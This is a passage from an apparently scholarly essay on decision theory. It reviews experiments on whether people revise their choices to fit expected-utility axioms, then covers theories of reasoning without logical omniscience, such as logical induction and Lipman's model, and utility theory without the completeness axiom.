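People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, which is odd if they cared about the rules they had picked. They may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they picked more rules and so faced more conflicts, leaving 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

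Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter study of Independence with 500 people online, and its results are much less favourable to Savage. Three-quarters picked Independence and a quarter picked its opposite. But when a conflict came up, people changed their lottery choices to fit Independence 31% of the time and to fit its opposite 31% of the time. Since people revised just as often to fit a perverse rule, these revisions are poor evidence that anyone saw the sense in Independence.

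The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which asks questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Below-average scorers changed their lottery choices to fit Independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%). Above-average scorers did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). If careful thought led people to Independence, we would expect the better scorers to side with it more than the others did, but they sided with it less. This is only a correlation, though, and many of the online participants may not have been paying close attention.

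### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Savage might reply that Independence is hard to take in all at once. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, broke it into six simpler principles. One is that a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries is no better or worse than a single lottery with the same overall odds. The researchers asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The only probabilities were 50% and 25%.

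When a student had answered two equivalent questions differently, the survey showed her both answers on one screen. She could say that it made sense to choose the same way in both or to choose differently. If she wanted her answers to match, she could change either or both. A student whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options from scratch or decline to rank them.

Benjamin and colleagues invited some of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. Among those students, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4% by the end of the second visit. Choosing at random would make 50% of cases inconsistent. Intransitive choices fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

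Inconsistencies declined over several rounds of reconsideration for every principle except the one about regret, which requires people to ignore what they would have received in circumstances that did not arise. Someone who picks the safe option because she would hate to have gambled and lost is thinking about such circumstances, so she may still accept her reason for the choice after she sees that it is inconsistent with the principle.

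Students' choices became more consistent after reconsideration, but Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the group's estimated risk aversion, which is roughly how much expected money people will give up to avoid uncertainty. The estimate comes from a model that assumes expected utility and treats every departure from it as error. It is also an average, so it could stay the same even if some students became bolder and others more careful. A financial adviser who relied on first answers could therefore estimate the group's risk aversion correctly but misjudge many individuals.

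### Violations that people stand by

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too attractive. The axioms may have looked better next to their nonsensical opposites, and nothing in the experiment suggested a reason to break a rule. Herweg's team therefore dropped the opposites, called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. The example below comes from their test of stochastic dominance.

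| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 pays €9 with a 42% chance and Lottery 2 with a 38% chance, so Lottery 1 dominates. But in the last column, someone who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. If large regrets bother her disproportionately, she might take Lottery 2 even though she knows that Lottery 1 dominates.

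In the main part of the experiment, 237 people in Bonn considered four axioms: transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence and Consistency. Consistency required people to treat two lotteries alike if they had the same odds and prizes, which differs from Nielsen and Rehbeck's axiom of the same name. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices under each axiom together, including those that had obeyed it.

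Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing her lotteries to fit it, and intentional if she ended up not endorsing the axiom and still violating it. They studied 237 people and four axioms, which gave 948 pairs of a person and an axiom. In 59% of these pairs the person never broke the axiom, and in 16% her behaviour was ambiguous. The remaining 25% were clear violations, and about 70% of those were intentional.

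The reported percentages imply that, of the 237 participants, 26 never broke an axiom, 26 broke axioms only by mistake, and 55 broke them only intentionally. The other 130 or so behaved in mixed or ambiguous ways. The headline finding that 52% reject the axioms is a share of the first three groups only. The 55 clear rejecters make up less than a quarter of all participants.

The 70% figure also depends heavily on who is included. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only among people who had picked the axiom at the start. Herweg and colleagues counted everyone, then repeated their analysis with only those who had first picked the axiom.

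| Axiom | Endorsed at the start | Broke it at least once | Intentional share of clear violations | Intentional share among initial endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 62.5% |

Counting only people who endorse an axiom lowers the share of intentional violations by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. Among these people, mistakes significantly outnumber intentional violations only for stochastic dominance. The other three axioms show no clear difference.

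Counting everyone is fairer to people who reject an axiom, but "intentional" is too strong a word for some of the violations this adds. About 71% of the intentional violations came from people who endorsed the axiom neither at the start nor at the end. Some of them surely disagreed with it, but others may not have understood it or may have wanted to make their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has no strong reason to let it choose for her. The remaining 29% are the clearest evidence of rejection, because these people endorsed an axiom, saw that they had broken it and gave it up.

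Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries in a plain format, which listed each lottery's prizes in increasing order without indicating which prizes coincided. The share of clear violations that were intentional stayed high, at 83% for Transitivity, 71% for Consistency and 86.5% for branch independence. This is evidence against regret as the whole explanation, because the plain format makes regret much harder to anticipate.

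By contrast, nobody violated stochastic dominance in the plain format. Either the columns had led people to act on regret, or they had made it hard to see that one lottery was better. People later corrected many of their violations, which suggests that they had often failed to see which lottery was better.

### Going through the axioms one at a time

Bayle and colleagues re-analysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data from 110 laboratory participants. The original analysis treated every lottery choice as a separate observation, although one person could make many, and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for repeated choices by the same person and compared each axiom with its opposite.

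Most of the original findings held up. People preferred every axiom to its opposite, and picking an axiom still did not make them better at obeying it. But people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Bayle and colleagues conclude that people do not treat violations of the other four axioms as mistakes, but for some of those axioms the data are too limited to support this. People changed their lotteries in 79% of their conflicts with Consistency, the highest rate for any axiom. Hardly anyone picked the opposite of Consistency, however, so there were only seven conflicts with that opposite to compare against. A comparison with so few cases on one side could easily miss a real difference.

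The null result for Independence is more convincing because the online study found the same result with far more conflicts. The result is also consistent with the experiments that followed Slovic and Tversky's design, in which explaining the principle did not reduce violations overall.

In 2025 Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 451 people, which tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, not transitivity. Violators changed their lotteries to fit the axiom 21% of the time, on average, and to fit its opposite 7% of the time. This difference confirms that people respond to the content of the rule, but they left most of their violations unchanged or dealt with them in some other way. 51% of participants had picked the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory study, so many online participants probably did not read the rules closely.

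The complexity of the axioms may explain some of the differences between them. Stochastic dominance, Independence and branch independence, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, all involve mixing lotteries, and people may not grasp that they have broken such a rule even when they are told so on screen. Benjamin and colleagues' success with simpler principles fits this explanation. Bayle and colleagues mention another possibility, that some of the tests were easier. In two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of Transitivity, one lottery was plainly better than the others, so anyone who chose in a cycle had probably not been concentrating and could easily see the mistake.

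### Did the revision uncover a preference or create one?

In all of these experiments, researchers suggest to people, more or less openly, that their answers deserve a second look, so participants may revise them to please the experimenter. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by also asking students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked. But students who see two clashing answers side by side may also guess that the researchers want them to match, and the check can't rule this out because answers that already match give no such hint.

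Researchers can reduce the pressure by letting people revisit their choices without mentioning any axiom or inconsistency. Herweg and colleagues review several experiments of this kind and report that, overall, choices moved closer to expected utility. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that if a person has learned nothing new, we have no particular reason to trust her second answer over her first. Explaining the inconsistency gives people better grounds for revising, but it also gives them a hint about which revision to make.

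The wording of an axiom can also be a hint, since someone who reads that a "rule" would have chosen differently may take the rule to be correct. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% picked branch independence, while in Bonn, where it was called a "choice assistant", 40% endorsed it. We can't attribute the whole gap to the label, because the experiments also differed in their diagrams, participants and sets of rules. But endorsement rates that vary this much can't simply measure how much people value the axiom.

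Even a sincere revision may not reveal what the person preferred all along. Suppose a friend points out to the flat viewer that she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. She agrees that this makes no sense and gives up her preference for A over C. Perhaps she has realised that she never cared much about C's small rooms. Or perhaps she felt least strongly about that comparison and dropped it to make her preferences consistent. An experimenter would record the same revision in both cases.

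Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised choices better reflect what people want, because people make them with more information. That is reasonable when someone has overlooked a fact, such as the better odds in a dominant lottery, but less obvious when they had no firm preference to begin with. One participant said that the choices that broke the axiom were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to follow the axiom. This person seems to have used the axiom to settle questions that were still open. The result may be a good considered preference, but it isn't evidence that the first choice misreported an earlier preference.

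Testing whether revisions last would help show why people make them. If someone changes her answer to fit an axiom, and weeks later obeys it in new choices without a reminder, she has probably adopted the axiom. If she goes back to her old pattern, the revision may have been a response to the particular screen that prompted it.

### Which axioms hold up best

Transitivity has the broadest support. Students in the retirement study removed most of their intransitive choices, and in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data people corrected cycles far more readily than they adopted the opposite rule. The Bonn results are the main evidence against it, but they depend largely on people who had not endorsed Transitivity. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also has support, but from fewer experiments, and the effect was much smaller in the larger experiment.

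In both experiments that measured support for axioms, stochastic dominance was the most popular, yet people broke it often and, in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, rarely corrected themselves. Violations vanished in Bonn when the layout made dominance easy to see, so the most likely explanation is that people accept the principle but have trouble recognising where it applies.

Independence is the axiom people are least likely to follow after reconsidering their choices. They like it in the abstract and accept most of its simpler parts, but many keep violating it after someone has explained why they shouldn't, and Allais's argument persuades people as well as Savage's does. Savage's change of mind was a reasonable response to the conflict between his choices and the axiom, but it is a poor predictor of how other people will respond.

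None of these experiments tested Completeness or Continuity. Benjamin and colleagues assumed both. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their design could not identify indifference, and a participant who had no preference between two lotteries still had to pick one. If she later changed her pick to fit an axiom, the change would count as correcting a mistake, even if all she had done wrong was answer before she had a view.

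## Preferences before the calculation is done

Many of the people in Bonn who chose a dominated lottery had probably not combined the figures. Their choices look like pre-computation preferences, which people hold before doing the sums. Mathematicians have studied these more closely than any other gut-level preferences, partly because the missing calculation has a right answer.

Ticket Y pays £10 if 17 × 24 is 408 and nothing otherwise. A player can have the ticket or £9 in cash. She glances at the multiplication, thinks 408 looks about right, and asks for the cash. Then she works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408. Now she wants the ticket, although she cares about money as much as before and nobody has told her anything.

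Her first choice was sensible given her confidence at the time. If she was 80% confident in 408 and valued small sums of money in proportion to their size, the ticket was worth 0.8 · £10 = £8 to her. She would have needed more than 90% confidence to prefer the ticket to £9.

### Why the standard theory calls her first choice incoherent

In Savage's theory, an option is a function that gives an outcome for each state of the world, and a state is a complete and consistent description of how things might be. 17 times 24 is 408 in every consistent description, so the ticket pays £10 in every state. That makes it the same function as a £10 note, and a player who prefers £9 to the ticket counts as preferring £9 to £10. Anyone who has done the multiplication can buy the ticket from her for £9. She then loses £1 in every state, which is the kind of sure loss that Dutch-book arguments rely on.

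Her 80% confidence also breaks the rules of probability, which require her to be at least as confident of B as of A if A implies B. "17 × 24 = 408" follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, so she must be as sure of it as she is of those rules. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which thinking can resolve, from uncertainty about facts that thinking can't reveal, such as how a coin landed.

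Savage acknowledged in 1967 that his postulates commit people to all the logical implications of what they know (quoted in Lipman 1999, *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*). He suspected that any attempt to relax this requirement would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

If we keep the theory and accept that the player was incoherent, we must also accept that nearly everyone is incoherent about nearly everything. We must also give the same verdict on someone who refuses the ticket at 80% confidence as on someone who refuses it while certain that the answer is 408, even though only the second has made a mistake she could see without multiplying.

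The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in 1967. Roughly, he replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows, and applied the laws of probability only to the logical relations she has recognised. Before multiplying, the player may give 408 a probability of 80%, as long as she gives the other answers 20% between them. Once she sees that the product is 408, she must move to 100%. Hacking's rule would also have allowed her to start at 5%. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that proposals of this kind leave open what her probability should be before she has the proof.

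### Adding states that are not really possible

If the player thinks the ticket might pay nothing, an obvious way to model her is to include a state in which it pays nothing. Philosophers call such states impossible possible worlds, because they are logically impossible but the person treats them as possible. Lipman gives three reasons not to add every impossible state at the start. First, the person would need preferences over far more options, which is odd to demand of someone with limited reasoning ability. Second, some of the states would be bizarre, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Third, for any set of states, Savage's theory requires sensible preferences on the supposition that the true state is in that set. Nobody has sensible preferences on the supposition that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* $10 more than *c*, and *c* $10 more than *a*.

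Lipman therefore works backwards from preferences. He assumes that we know how the person would rank her options after receiving any consistent body of information, however much or little she thinks about it. Suppose the player prefers £9 when we show her the ticket, but prefers the ticket when we also tell her that 17 times 24 is 408. The extra sentence adds nothing logically, yet it changes her preference, so she had not recognised that it follows. Lipman represents this by adding a state in which the terms of the ticket hold and the extra sentence doesn't. He aims to show that she maximises expected utility over the enlarged set of states.

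This works only if her preferences meet certain conditions. Say that information I *covers* information J if J follows from I and telling her J on top of I would change none of her preferences. Then, roughly:

1. Whatever information she has, numbers can represent her ranking. This makes the ranking complete and transitive.
2. If I covers J and J covers K, then I covers K.
3. I covers J exactly when I covers each statement in J taken singly.

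Lipman proves that all three are necessary. They are also sufficient if the language contains at least one contradiction, or if the way she values outcomes once she knows which state she is in meets a further condition.

The ticket example shows how easily someone halfway through a sum could violate the second and third conditions. Suppose the player has a few seconds, which is enough time to get from the bare sum to the two partial products, or from the partial products to 408, but not from the bare sum to 408. That violates condition 2, and Lipman acknowledges that his model rules out anyone with a fixed amount of thinking time. Or suppose that telling her only that 17 × 20 is 340, or only that 17 × 4 is 68, changes nothing, but telling her both makes the answer obvious and she asks for the ticket. That violates condition 3. The model therefore fits people with stable blind spots better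 than people who are interrupted.

Even when the conditions hold, more than one set of added states will usually fit the same preferences. Lipman also places no restriction on what an option pays in the impossible states. If the ticket pays nothing in an impossible state, the player's choice of £9 shows that she gives that state a probability above 10%. If it pays £7 there instead, the same choice is consistent with a probability of one half, since the ticket's expected value is then 0.5 · £10 + 0.5 · £7 = £8.50. One of Lipman's own constructions gives every state the same probability and adjusts the imaginary payoffs to fit the preferences. The probabilities in his representation therefore needn't measure how much the player doubts her arithmetic.

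Representing someone's behaviour as expected-utility maximisation on an enlarged set of states doesn't show that a failure to recognise logical equivalences caused it. Lipman proves that someone who recognises every logical equivalence but violates Savage's sure-thing principle can also be represented this way, with a suitable enlargement. Given enough extra states, several quite different departures from the standard theory can all be represented as expected-utility maximisation.

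Lipman's options are still functions defined on the truly possible states, so the ticket and a £10 note remain the same option. He can describe a player who undervalues the ticket when the only alternatives are cash sums below £10, but he can't describe her preferring the note to the ticket when offered both. At the end of the paper he suggests defining options by their descriptions instead, which would remove the problem.

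### Finding the step someone has missed

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) studies preferences over bets described by lists of statements. Each bet pays a fixed sum if at least one statement on its list is true. A person perceives that one statement implies another if adding the first to a list that contains the second never makes the bet more attractive to her.

A player in a raffle with numbered balls holds a bet that wins if the number drawn is 17 times 24. If she would pay a penny more for a bet that also wins if the number is 408, she hasn't recognised that the two conditions are the same. A single refusal to pay is only weak evidence that she has recognised it, because the definition requires her to be indifferent for every possible list of winning conditions. Offering her the second bet may also prompt her to multiply.

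Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply the method to a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. Of these participants, 85% judged her more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some psychologists think participants heard "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". Others think they took "and" to mean "or". Participants would give the same ranking under either reading, but they would bet differently.

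| How the person reads the statements | Pays to add "teller and feminist" to a bet on "teller"? | Pays to add "teller" to a bet on "teller and feminist"? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logic | No | Yes |
| "Teller" excludes being a feminist | Yes | Yes |
| "And" means "or" | Yes | No |

Under weak conditions, preferences over such bets identify a set of states and which statements the person takes to be true in each. This identifies more than Lipman's method does. It also distinguishes learning a fact, which rules out some states, from realising an implication, which may leave all the states in place but change which statements the person takes to be true in them. For example, someone who had thought "teller" excluded feminists might realise that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and so come to take "teller" to be true in the state where Linda is both. This bears on Staffel's dispute with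 those who treat reasoning as a source of new evidence, because the person learns something without receiving evidence or ruling out any states.

A missed implication can also lead someone to take a plainly worse option. Suppose option *f* pays 4 if Linda is a teller and 2 if she isn't, while option *g* pays 3 if she is a teller or a feminist teller and 1 if she isn't a teller. In standard logic, *f* always pays one more than *g*. But someone who thinks "teller" excludes feminists allows for a state in which Linda is a feminist teller but not a teller. In that state *f* pays 2, while the terms of *g* specify both 3 and 1. If the person takes the payoff to be 3, *g* pays one more than *f* in that state and one less in every other, so *g* has the higher expected payoff if they consider that state more than 50% likely.

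Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model a cautious person, who prefers one option to another only if it does better on every reading of both. If she considers that state 80% likely, she has no preference between *f* and *g*, since *g* is worse on one reading and better on the other. An analyst who forces her to choose might record a violation of dominance, when her ranking is actually incomplete because she doesn't understand the terms.

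### Measuring confidence in someone who misses implications

We can't use most representation theorems to measure how confident the player was before she multiplied, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* avoids this problem by using only a person's preferences over outcomes and simple gambles with two outcomes.

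The method, which comes from Frank Ramsey, has three steps. The first is to find a proposition that the person treats as an even chance. If she prefers one prize to another, but doesn't care which of the two she gets when the proposition is true and which when it is false, her confidence in it must be one half. Gambles on such propositions then show how far apart her utilities are, just as gambles with known odds did for the flats. Finally, her confidence in any proposition P is

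Cr(P) = (*U*(gamble on P) − *U*(worse prize)) / (*U*(better prize) − *U*(worse prize)).

If the player is indifferent between the ticket and £8, and her utility is proportional to money, her confidence that 17 times 24 is 408 is (8 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.8.

These degrees of confidence can violate the laws of probability. Elliott gives an example of someone who is 75% confident of P but only 25% confident of "P or Q". People can also be less than certain of logical truths and give some credence to contradictions. The main version of the theorem still requires a person's confidence in P and in not-P to add up to 1, and requires equal confidence in statements the person believes equivalent.

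Within the fragment, the theorem requires rankings of the outcomes and gambles to be complete and transitive, and the number must not depend on the prizes. If a player's utility is proportional to money and she values a £10 ticket on a sum at £8, she must value a £20 ticket on the same sum at £16. Elliott admits that completeness is implausible for many ordinary people even in so small a domain. It seems especially doubtful when the player has only glanced at the sum and may have no exact figure in mind. The theorem therefore drops logical omniscience but keeps completeness, the axiom that first preferences have the most trouble satisfying.

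### Prices for statements nobody has proved yet

Elliott's theorem gives a way to measure confidence but not to tell whether it is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the idea of a sure loss to get a standard for reasonable confidence in statements that one has not yet proved.

In a market that trades shares in mathematical statements, a *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit using a polynomial-time strategy. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 80 cents corresponds to 80% confidence. Traders buy and sell at each day's prices while a slow process proves theorems one after another. A strategy is polynomial-time if the time needed to compute it on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if, judged by what the process has proved so far, her possible losses never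 exceed some fixed limit while her possible gains grow without limit.

The prices can be incoherent on any given day. Suppose that on the first day "17 × 24 = 408" costs 30 cents and "17 × 24 is not 408" also costs 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 60 cents and is certain to receive $1. Her 40-cent profit is enough for the market to fail the ordinary Dutch-book standard. If the market makes the same mistake about a thousand different calculations, she makes $400. But if it then stops, her gains are limited, and the market can still be a logical inductor. The criterion forbids only mistakes that the market goes on making forever and that a reasonably fast program could detect.

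*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if prices ignored a pattern that a fast program can find, a trader could use it to exploit them, so prices must eventually reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that its prices become fully coherent in the limit. Its prices reflect many patterns well before the slow process proves the individual cases. For statements that look random to any fast program, such as "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for large *n*, the price settles near 10 cents.

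The criterion barely constrains early judgments. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, as long as the prices remain computable. The market could price every true multiplication at one cent for its first million days. So the criterion allows the player's 80%, but it also allows 8%, or 80% for both 408 and 409. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take, and that the algorithm is impractical.

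The player has done thousands of multiplications since childhood, so a defender could reasonably expect her snap estimate of 17 times 24 to reflect that experience. This doesn't follow from the logical induction criterion, which doesn't require a logical inductor to have learned anything after any finite amount of experience, however large.

Garrabrant and colleagues include a more useful standard for first judgments among the goals they took from earlier writers. Someone who recognises that two statements exclude each other should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even before she can tell which is true. The player may not know the product, but she can see that it is not both 408 and 409. This standard is close to Hacking's proposal, and it relies only on what she has already noticed. A person can try to meet it immediately, rather than eventually as logical inductors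 do.

### Valuing things without a utility function

Logical induction is a theory of belief, so to say what the player should *prefer* we also need values. These are usually supplied by a utility function over complete possible worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that this is the wrong place to start. He argues against the view that a rational agent has a utility function that computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe.

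His main example involves a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a possible history as a string of digits, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. A program can search the string for a 1 and report 10 when it finds one. But if the history is all zeros, the program searches forever, since no finite stretch of zeros rules out a later press. So no program can compute this utility function, even though the preference is easy to understand.

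Demski proposes to value events directly, following a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed. An event is anything one can think about, such as "I live in flat B", and need not specify everything else in the world. When two events A and B exclude each other, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

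*V*(A or B) = (P(A) · *V*(A) + P(B) · *V*(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The standard approach derives such averages from the utilities of worlds. Here the agent starts with the values of events, which only have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the button never being pressed, 1/4 to a press on the first day, 1/8 to a press on the second, and so on. The value of the situation starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that a press ever comes falls to 1/3 and the value falls to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/5 and the value is −6. The agent can update these numbers every day without ever evaluating the infinite string of zeros.

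The framework still requires all the values to be coherent, which Demski concedes can be very difficult to maintain. He therefore prefers a version based on logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations of value in any way that a fast trader can't keep exploiting. The player's case then needs no special treatment. She expects £8 from the ticket before she multiplies and £10 afterwards, and there is no underlying utility function that her first estimate could have gotten wrong.

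This suits gut preferences in one respect. When the flat viewer walks into B, she reacts to the prospect of living there, and she is unlikely to have scored every complete future that contains it. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

In a review published alongside the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, agrees that an agent shouldn't need to know the ultimate physics of the universe before it can want anything. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full theory would have to specify what language the propositions are in and how their values change with observation, and prove that agents who follow it do well. She also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions,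 by defining utility over people, flats or whatever else the agent cares about and letting the agent learn the physics later.

She also doubts that we need utilities that no program can compute, which can leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose pressing the button on day *n* were worth 10 − 1/*n*. Waiting one more day would always be slightly better, but waiting forever would be a disaster. Demski has replied that an agent could aim to keep its losses within a limit instead of looking for the best plan. He also says he wants a theory that doesn't exclude preferences people actually have.

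Kosoy's strongest objection is that valuing events doesn't always avoid uncomputability. Suppose a randomly chosen computer program decides when someone presses the button, with a press on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. We can calculate the chance of a press on any particular day. But the chance that a press *ever* comes is the chance that a random program eventually halts, which no algorithm can calculate to a guaranteed accuracy. The value of the situation is therefore uncomputable, as the utility function was. Demski's example worked because he could choose convenient probabilities.

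For first preferences, the dispute over infinite histories matters less than the dispute over what people evaluate. Kosoy's proposal handles the flats well if the viewer has a settled ranking of flats described in everyday terms. Demski's proposal lets the value of "I live in flat B" change through thought alone, which is closer to how first preferences work, but so far he has shown only that such changes are permissible, not which ones are reasonable. Kosoy has suggested treating people's preferences as changing over time in ways that no principle of rationality dictates, so we would have to learn them by observation. If she is right, how gut preferences become considered ones is mainly a question for psychology.

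### Learning which promises to trust

Logical inductors set prices but don't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023), describes an agent that does make decisions. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. For each problem, it picks an option, states the reward it expects and then receives a reward. It also considers hypotheses, which are rules that give a recommended option and a promised reward for each problem.

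Roughly, the agent is rational if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if some efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards keep falling short of the predictions.

Suppose that every day the player chooses between £9 in cash and a new ticket that pays £10 if a multiplication is correct, which it always is. One hypothesis is "do the multiplication, take the ticket if it checks out, and expect £10". If she always takes the cash and expects £9, this hypothesis predicts more than she expects every day, so she has to test it repeatedly. She gets exactly £10 each time, so she has no grounds for rejecting it and must raise her own estimate to £10 on all but finitely many days. Since her estimates can't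 exceed her rewards on average, she must also end up taking the ticket on nearly all days. Similarly, if each ticket pays £10 when a particular remote digit of π is a 7, she learns to value the tickets at about £1.

Again, the theory doesn't constrain her first choice. She can take the cash on the first day, or for the first thousand days, and still be rational in this sense. She is irrational if she habitually ignores a method that works, much as a money pump often shows that a habit of trading is irrational. The theory doesn't cover when a calculation is worth the effort, which is a question for models of how long to think.

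It also depends on the agent facing similar problems many times and finding out how each choice went. Someone who shops for groceries every week is in roughly that position. The flat viewer may rent only a handful of homes in her life, and she never finds out what living in the ones she didn't rent would have been like.

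## Models without completeness: sets of utility functions

The flat viewer can't rent a hundred homes to find out what she likes. She has to choose with the preferences she has now, and these don't rank every pair of flats. A model of her first preferences should leave some pairs unranked too, but still help someone predict her choice or advise her.

### What coherence still requires

The viewer's preferences can satisfy coherent extendibility despite their gaps, since it requires only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other axioms. Schwarz calls this completability in *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his textbook. The requirement rules out cycles, because adding rankings can't remove one. It also rules out less obvious conflicts. Suppose she prefers A to B and A to a third flat, C, but would rather toss a coin between B and C than take A. Any two of these preferences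 are compatible, but all three are not. If A has a utility of 1, then B and C must each have less than 1, and so must an even chance of B or C. She could easily have all three preferences at first sight, perhaps because the coin toss sounds like getting a bit of both.

Coherent extendibility is a weak requirement. Someone with no preferences at all satisfies it, and so does someone who prefers B to A+ and A+ to A but has never compared B with A. Her ranking lacks a comparison that Transitivity requires, but she can add it without changing her other preferences. This leniency suits first preferences, because a person can meet the requirement before she has drawn every conclusion that follows from them.

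But an adviser learns little when the viewer passes. He can learn more by checking where all the acceptable ways of completing her ranking agree. If they all rank A+ above A, he can recommend A+ over A without knowing how she will settle the other comparisons.

### From one utility function to a set

Aumann (1962) gave the first systematic theory of expected utility without Completeness in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. She prefers the lottery when those odds are reversed, but she will not name the odds at which she would switch. Aumann doubted that rationality required her to name them.

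He kept a single utility function but weakened the requirements on it. If a person prefers X to Y, X must have the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, their expected utilities must be equal. The converse need not hold, so higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference.

A single utility function in Aumann's sense loses information. Take a viewer who ranks A+ above A and has no other preferences. A weight *w* of 0.5 on space puts B level with A and below A+, while a weight of 0.6 puts B first. Both functions put A+ above A, so both are utilities in Aumann's sense, although they disagree about B. Someone who had only one of the functions couldn't tell which of its comparisons were the viewer's own.

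Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in passing that dropping Completeness would lead to a utility with several dimensions, and Aumann wasn't sure how to work that out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did so by using a set *U* of utility functions:

X ≽ Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every *u* in *U*.

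The viewer prefers X to Y if X does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. She is indifferent if the two do equally well on every function. If X does better on some functions and Y on others, she has no ranking of them. Unlike a single number for each option, the set can distinguish having no ranking from being indifferent.

Dubra and colleagues keep Transitivity and Independence, and assume that every option is at least as good as itself. Under their version of Continuity, if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second. For any finite list of outcomes, and for many infinite ones, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when some set of utility functions represents it.

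Such a set also yields a utility in Aumann's sense. If the set is finite, averaging its functions works, because an option that scores at least as high on every function and higher on one has a higher average. Dubra and colleagues extend this to infinite sets with a weighted sum.

Infinite cases need more care, though this doesn't affect a choice among a few flats. Aumann (1964) corrected one of his original theorems, which holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, or under a stronger form of continuity. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) studies the condition that if mixing X into Y always gives something better than Z, however small the share of X, then Y is at least as good as Z. Together with Independence, this condition guarantees a representing set when the options vary along a countable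 number of dimensions. The guarantee can fail when the dimensions are uncountable, that is, too many to list even in an infinite sequence.

### Ranking the flats with a range of weights

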